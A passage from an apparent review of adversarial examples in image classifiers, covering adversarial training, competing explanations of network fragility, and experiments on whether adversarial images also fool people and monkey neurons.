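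Adversarial training leaves most of the network's design unchanged. The robust ResNet-50s have the same layers and ReLUs as the undefended one, yet they keep 29% to 35% accuracy under an attack that reduces the undefended network's accuracy to zero. Nearly linear units therefore aren't enough to make a network this fragile. The weights also matter, as they do in a linear classifier, where adversarial training shrinks any weight that helps an attacker more than it helps the classifier. The linear view is still a good explanation of why ordinary training leaves networks so vulnerable.

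The fragile-pattern view fits these results best. It implies that a new training goal should help where a new architecture alone does not, and that robustness should reduce accuracy somewhat. But an average loss of 8.8 points doesn't show that the lost accuracy came from fragile patterns, since a harder learning problem could have the same effect. Comparing the loss across classes would be a better test. If the view is right, robust networks should lose the most accuracy on terriers and other breeds that differ only in fine detail, and that loss should persist even with far more data.

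On the superposition view, larger networks should be easier to defend because they have more room to keep features apart. Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of filters in Inception v3 from half to twice the usual number. With one-step adversarial training, wider networks kept a larger share of their accuracy under one-step attacks, and mostly under iterated ones too. Without adversarial training, a network of intermediate width was the most robust, and widening it further made it easier to fool. Extra room therefore seems to help only when the network is trained to be robust. Larger networks are also better at learning hard tasks in general, so their advantage would be expected on any of the four views.

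## Whether people are fooled by the same images

Adversarial examples transfer between networks of quite different designs, so researchers have tested whether they also transfer to people. By the usual definition, no adversarial example can fool a person, because an image counts as one only if a person still sees the original object. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by counting an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered photograph.

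If the human brain resists a class of adversarial examples, a system can recognise objects well without being vulnerable to them. High-dimensional input alone would therefore not make vision fragile, since a photograph on a screen has as many pixel values for a person as for a network. But if a perturbation designed to make a network answer "cat" also makes people slightly more likely to answer "cat", it probably contains something cat-like that people can see.

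People might also have their own adversarial examples that fool no network. Ford and colleagues' argument about errors in noise applies to any classifier that makes mistakes, and *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) points out that people make mistakes too.

### Photographs flashed for a fraction of a second

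Elsayed and colleagues grouped some of the ImageNet classes into three easily distinguished pairs, which were cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They altered each photograph to make ten ImageNet networks at once classify it as the other member of its pair. They placed a filter in front of the networks to imitate the eye by blurring the image away from the centre of gaze. Each perturbation reached 32 grey levels out of 255, eight times the usual limit of 4. People could notice such a change, but with enough time they generally still saw the original object.

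The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a rapid series of random patterns, and pressed a button to choose one of the two classes. People make mistakes at this speed even on unaltered photographs, so a weak influence can show up in their error rate.

Participants were less accurate on attacked photographs than on clean ones. To check whether the perturbations had simply damaged the pictures, Elsayed and colleagues also tested photographs with the perturbation turned upside down. The flipped perturbation is equally strong, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Most participants did worse with the real perturbation than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on the vegetables. Veerabadran and colleagues, reporting what appears to be the same experiment, estimate that the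 error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real perturbation than with the flipped one.

A flipped perturbation does not entirely rule out damage to the image as the explanation, because it may cover a less important part of the picture. Another condition avoids this problem by showing participants, for example, an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and asking them to answer "cat" or "dog". People have no obvious reason to prefer "dog" when part of an aeroplane is hidden, yet they chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs. The perturbations here were slightly larger, at 40 grey levels, and the bias was statistically significant only in people's faster answers.

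The effect mostly disappears without a time limit. In a later version with 50 people and unlimited viewing, the error rate on cats and dogs was 13.5% with the real perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues think this difference may come from damage to the picture. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that longer viewing lets the brain use feedback connections, which the attacked networks lack. These connections may make people more robust, or people may still be vulnerable to perturbations that an attack on a network without feedback does not find.

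### Guessing the network's label

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people can work out how a network labels images that fool it. In most of the paper's eight experiments, 200 people recruited online looked at such images and guessed the network's label, with no time limit. Many of the images were the evolved fooling images that AlexNet had labelled with high confidence.

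Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of people who matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated how often people matched it on average.

| Images and choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
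| Evolved patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, but asked "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight images for each label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered MNIST digits, nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small visible patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

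The share of people who match the network more often than chance gives a very different impression from how often people match it. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person needed only two matches to count as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the network by this method. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on even half of the images.

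They also criticise the choice of wrong labels, because random alternatives can make the network's label easy to guess. AlexNet labelled one image, a fluorescent orange curve, "volcano". That is an easy guess against random labels, but "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" fit an orange glow too. Dujmović and colleagues chose similar alternatives for ten of the images and asked 100 people to pick from four labels for each. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. Another 100 people, who chose between the network's label and three random ones, agreed 49.8% of the time.

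The competing labels were picked by eye because they resembled the image, so people's agreement with the network was almost certain to fall somewhat. But the network had all thousand labels to choose from and still gave its answer more than 99% confidence. People seem to have noticed a colour or a curve that fits many classes, while the network treated the image as clear evidence for one.

Dujmović and colleagues also made new static-like images by following the gradients of AlexNet and ResNet-18. When people picked which of three such images matched a label, they did no better than chance. People also chose among competing labels for 20 images that at least nine of ten networks had labeled the same way, and they agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance. Patterns that transfer well between networks therefore need not transfer to people.

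Few of these images resemble the altered panda. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in it, and suggest that this may be due to the limits of the eye rather than how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail on changes people see easily, such as a new colour or an unusual pose, so the limits of the eye can't be the main difference.

### Small changes without a time limit

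Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 grey levels, and let people look for as long as they liked. The photographs came from other collections, but the attacked networks were ImageNet classifiers. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class:

- One version of a cat photograph was perturbed to look more like a cat to the networks and the other less like one.
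- One version of another object was perturbed towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation reversed left to right.
- One version of an unrelated photograph was perturbed towards one class and the other towards a different class. The question alternated between these two classes.

People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the version that the networks favoured. Averaged over all perturbation sizes, the difference from chance was 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. The effect grew with the size of the perturbation and was reliable even at 2 grey levels.

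Each design has a weakness. A perturbation might make a cat look more like a cat just by sharpening the picture, and the reversed perturbation was less noticeable than the original. The last design avoids both problems, because people gave different answers about the same two pictures depending on the question. But they had to answer questions that seem to make no sense, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

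In this last experiment, people gave the predicted answer 52% of the time when the perturbation was 2 grey levels. A network that was not used to make the perturbations gave it 85.3% of the time. If we assume that every choice not determined by the perturbation was a 50/50 guess, the perturbation determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

That small effect also depends on the task. Both pictures show the same omelette, so it doesn't help people choose between them, and a faint influence can affect their choice. When people had to name the object in a single altered image, they made few mistakes even at 16 grey levels.

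People may be responding to fairly ordinary visual structure. In a further experiment, about 400 people saw perturbations aimed at the same class, made with either a transformer or a convolutional network, and chose which looked more like the target. They chose the transformer's version more often. Its perturbations tended to follow the edges in the photograph, and people's choices were weakly correlated with how strongly each perturbation followed them.

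### Perturbations made with robust networks

Changing the network that guides the attack makes a much larger difference. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) made perturbations with an undefended ResNet-50 and with versions adversarially trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and then chose one of the nine animal categories of Restricted ImageNet.

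At an L2 budget of 30, untargeted perturbations generated using the network adversarially trained at a budget of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. Targeted perturbations made people choose the intended category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from the undefended network had almost no effect, and neither did moving the photograph the same distance towards a random photograph of the target category.

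An L2 budget of 30 is large, corresponding to a root-mean-square change of about 20 grey levels per pixel value. Gaziv and colleagues note that attacks usually have budgets of 3 or less. But two natural images are typically about 130 apart, so the altered photograph is still much closer to its original than to a typical other photograph. Random noise of this size raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

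Viewing time didn't explain the result either, since at a budget of 20 the effect was about the same whether people saw the picture for 100 or 800 milliseconds. The robust network often adds recognisable features of the target animal, so people may be seeing an animal that is partly there rather than misjudging the picture. These experiments therefore show how little a photograph has to change before people see something else, but not that people overlook an obvious object the way networks do.

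### Attacking an observer without a gradient

All these experiments attack a network and then test whether the resulting images also fool people. Nobody can compute the input gradient of a human observer, so comparing a person with a network attacked through its own gradient is biased against the network.

People's resistance to perturbations made to fool a network is weak evidence that human vision is robust, because a second network can also resist them and still be easy to fool. Plain attacks on ResNet-50 rarely fooled a vision transformer, although an undefended transformer is easy to fool with perturbations computed from its own gradient.

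For a fairer comparison, Gaziv and colleagues tested their perturbations on a second robust network, trained in the same way from different random weights. Perturbations had to be roughly twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted this network. People are therefore more resistant to these attacks than the robust ResNet-50, but by a much smaller factor than a comparison with undefended networks suggests.

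In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closer to attacking a brain directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps recognise objects. They then fitted a robust network to predict the responses, made adversarial images for the fitted network, and showed those images to the monkey. Each day's recordings improved the fit for the next day's attack.

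At an L2 budget of 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days because the model of the brain improved, so the measured sensitivity is only a lower limit. Even so, the sites were slightly more sensitive than comparable units in adversarially trained networks, though about ten times less sensitive than those in an undefended ResNet-50. These measurements come from single sites in one monkey. The brain combines the activity of many neurons, so what the animal perceives could be more stable than the response of any one of them.

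### Images that make networks disagree

Small perturbations test a network only on images close to real photographs. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) proposed a broader test that uses images two networks classify differently. A person can't agree with both networks, so every answer is evidence against at least one of them.

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues applied this method to four adversarially trained ImageNet networks: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. They used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs, and searched over its inputs for a picture x that minimises

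−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities given by the two networks. The result is low only if one network is confident that the picture shows, say, a lion, while the other is confident that it shows a race car. The search is evolutionary and needs no gradients, so a network can't escape it by hiding its gradient.

They used eight classes, which give 56 ordered pairs. For each class pair and each of the six pairs of networks, they kept the three most divisive pictures, 1,008 in all. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, choosing between the two networks' answers with no time limit, so ten people judged each picture.

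Each network predicted people's individual choices on pictures made against it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about as well as a coin toss. The majority judgment of the other nine people predicted those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so ambiguity in the pictures can't fully explain the networks' poor predictions. Even when all ten people agreed, no network's agreement with them differed reliably from chance.

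The four networks had to average 50% because each answer matched exactly one of the two networks being compared. An individual network could still score well above 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, with realistic variation between individuals, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. With real participants, none of the four networks came close to this, and none was clearly more human-like than the others.

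The search selects images on which the networks disagree, so these scores are a poor guide to how well the networks match people on ordinary photographs. Suppose two networks each agree with people on 95 of 100 photographs and make their mistakes on different ones. They disagree on ten photographs, and each matches people on five of them. Someone who saw only those ten would conclude that neither network predicts people's answers better than chance.

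Adversarial training constrains a network's outputs only on images close to photographs. These pictures may be more than 4/255 from any photograph, so the result doesn't contradict the networks' robust accuracy.

A fairer comparison uses networks that the search did not target. The four networks each matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures made against the other three. Seventeen further robust networks averaged 67.3% on all the pictures, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these networks, those that were more accurate under attack did not agree with people more often.

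This 14-point gap is better evidence of a general difference between networks and people, but the selection of pictures probably still enlarges it. Every picture had already led one robust network to disagree with any given person, and networks often share mistakes. Nobody has searched in the same way for pictures on which two particular people disagree, which would require a model of each person's vision.

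### Consequences for the four views

Human vision is weaker evidence against the geometric view than one might expect, because it does not yet prove that a classifier can avoid nearby errors in high dimensions. People resist perturbations made for undefended networks and perform well in noise, but neither fact shows how far a photograph is from an image they would misclassify. If noise of L2 norm 30 caused errors in 1.8% of cases and the boundary near each photograph were flat, Ford and colleagues' formula would put a person's nearest error only about 0.16 away. The measured increase in errors is too uncertain to take that figure literally, and some mistakes come from inattention.

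Salvatore and colleagues treat the human concept of a class as having the same dimension as the class's photographs, roughly 20, but they did not ask people which images they would accept as members of the class. People still recognise most photographs after random noise has shifted nearly every pixel, so the set of images they accept extends in far more directions than the photographs do.

These experiments hardly test the linear and superposition views. People respond weakly to perturbations made for an undefended network, which suggests that they are not very sensitive in the same directions, but this doesn't show whether human vision is nearly linear. None of the experiments measured how features overlap in the brain. On the superposition view, networks with similar overlaps should share adversarial examples, but these examples could fail to transfer to people for many reasons other than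 a difference in overlap.

The fragile-pattern view has the most support. If ordinary networks use patterns that people ignore, and adversarial training removes many of them, then perturbations from robust networks should affect people much more than those from ordinary ones. Gaziv and colleagues found this when they compared ordinary and robust networks of the same design. The small biases in the omelette experiment also suggest that the perturbations contain something related to the target class. But the perturbations may just slightly strengthen visible edges and shapes, so the biases don't show that people respond to the fragile patterns themselves.
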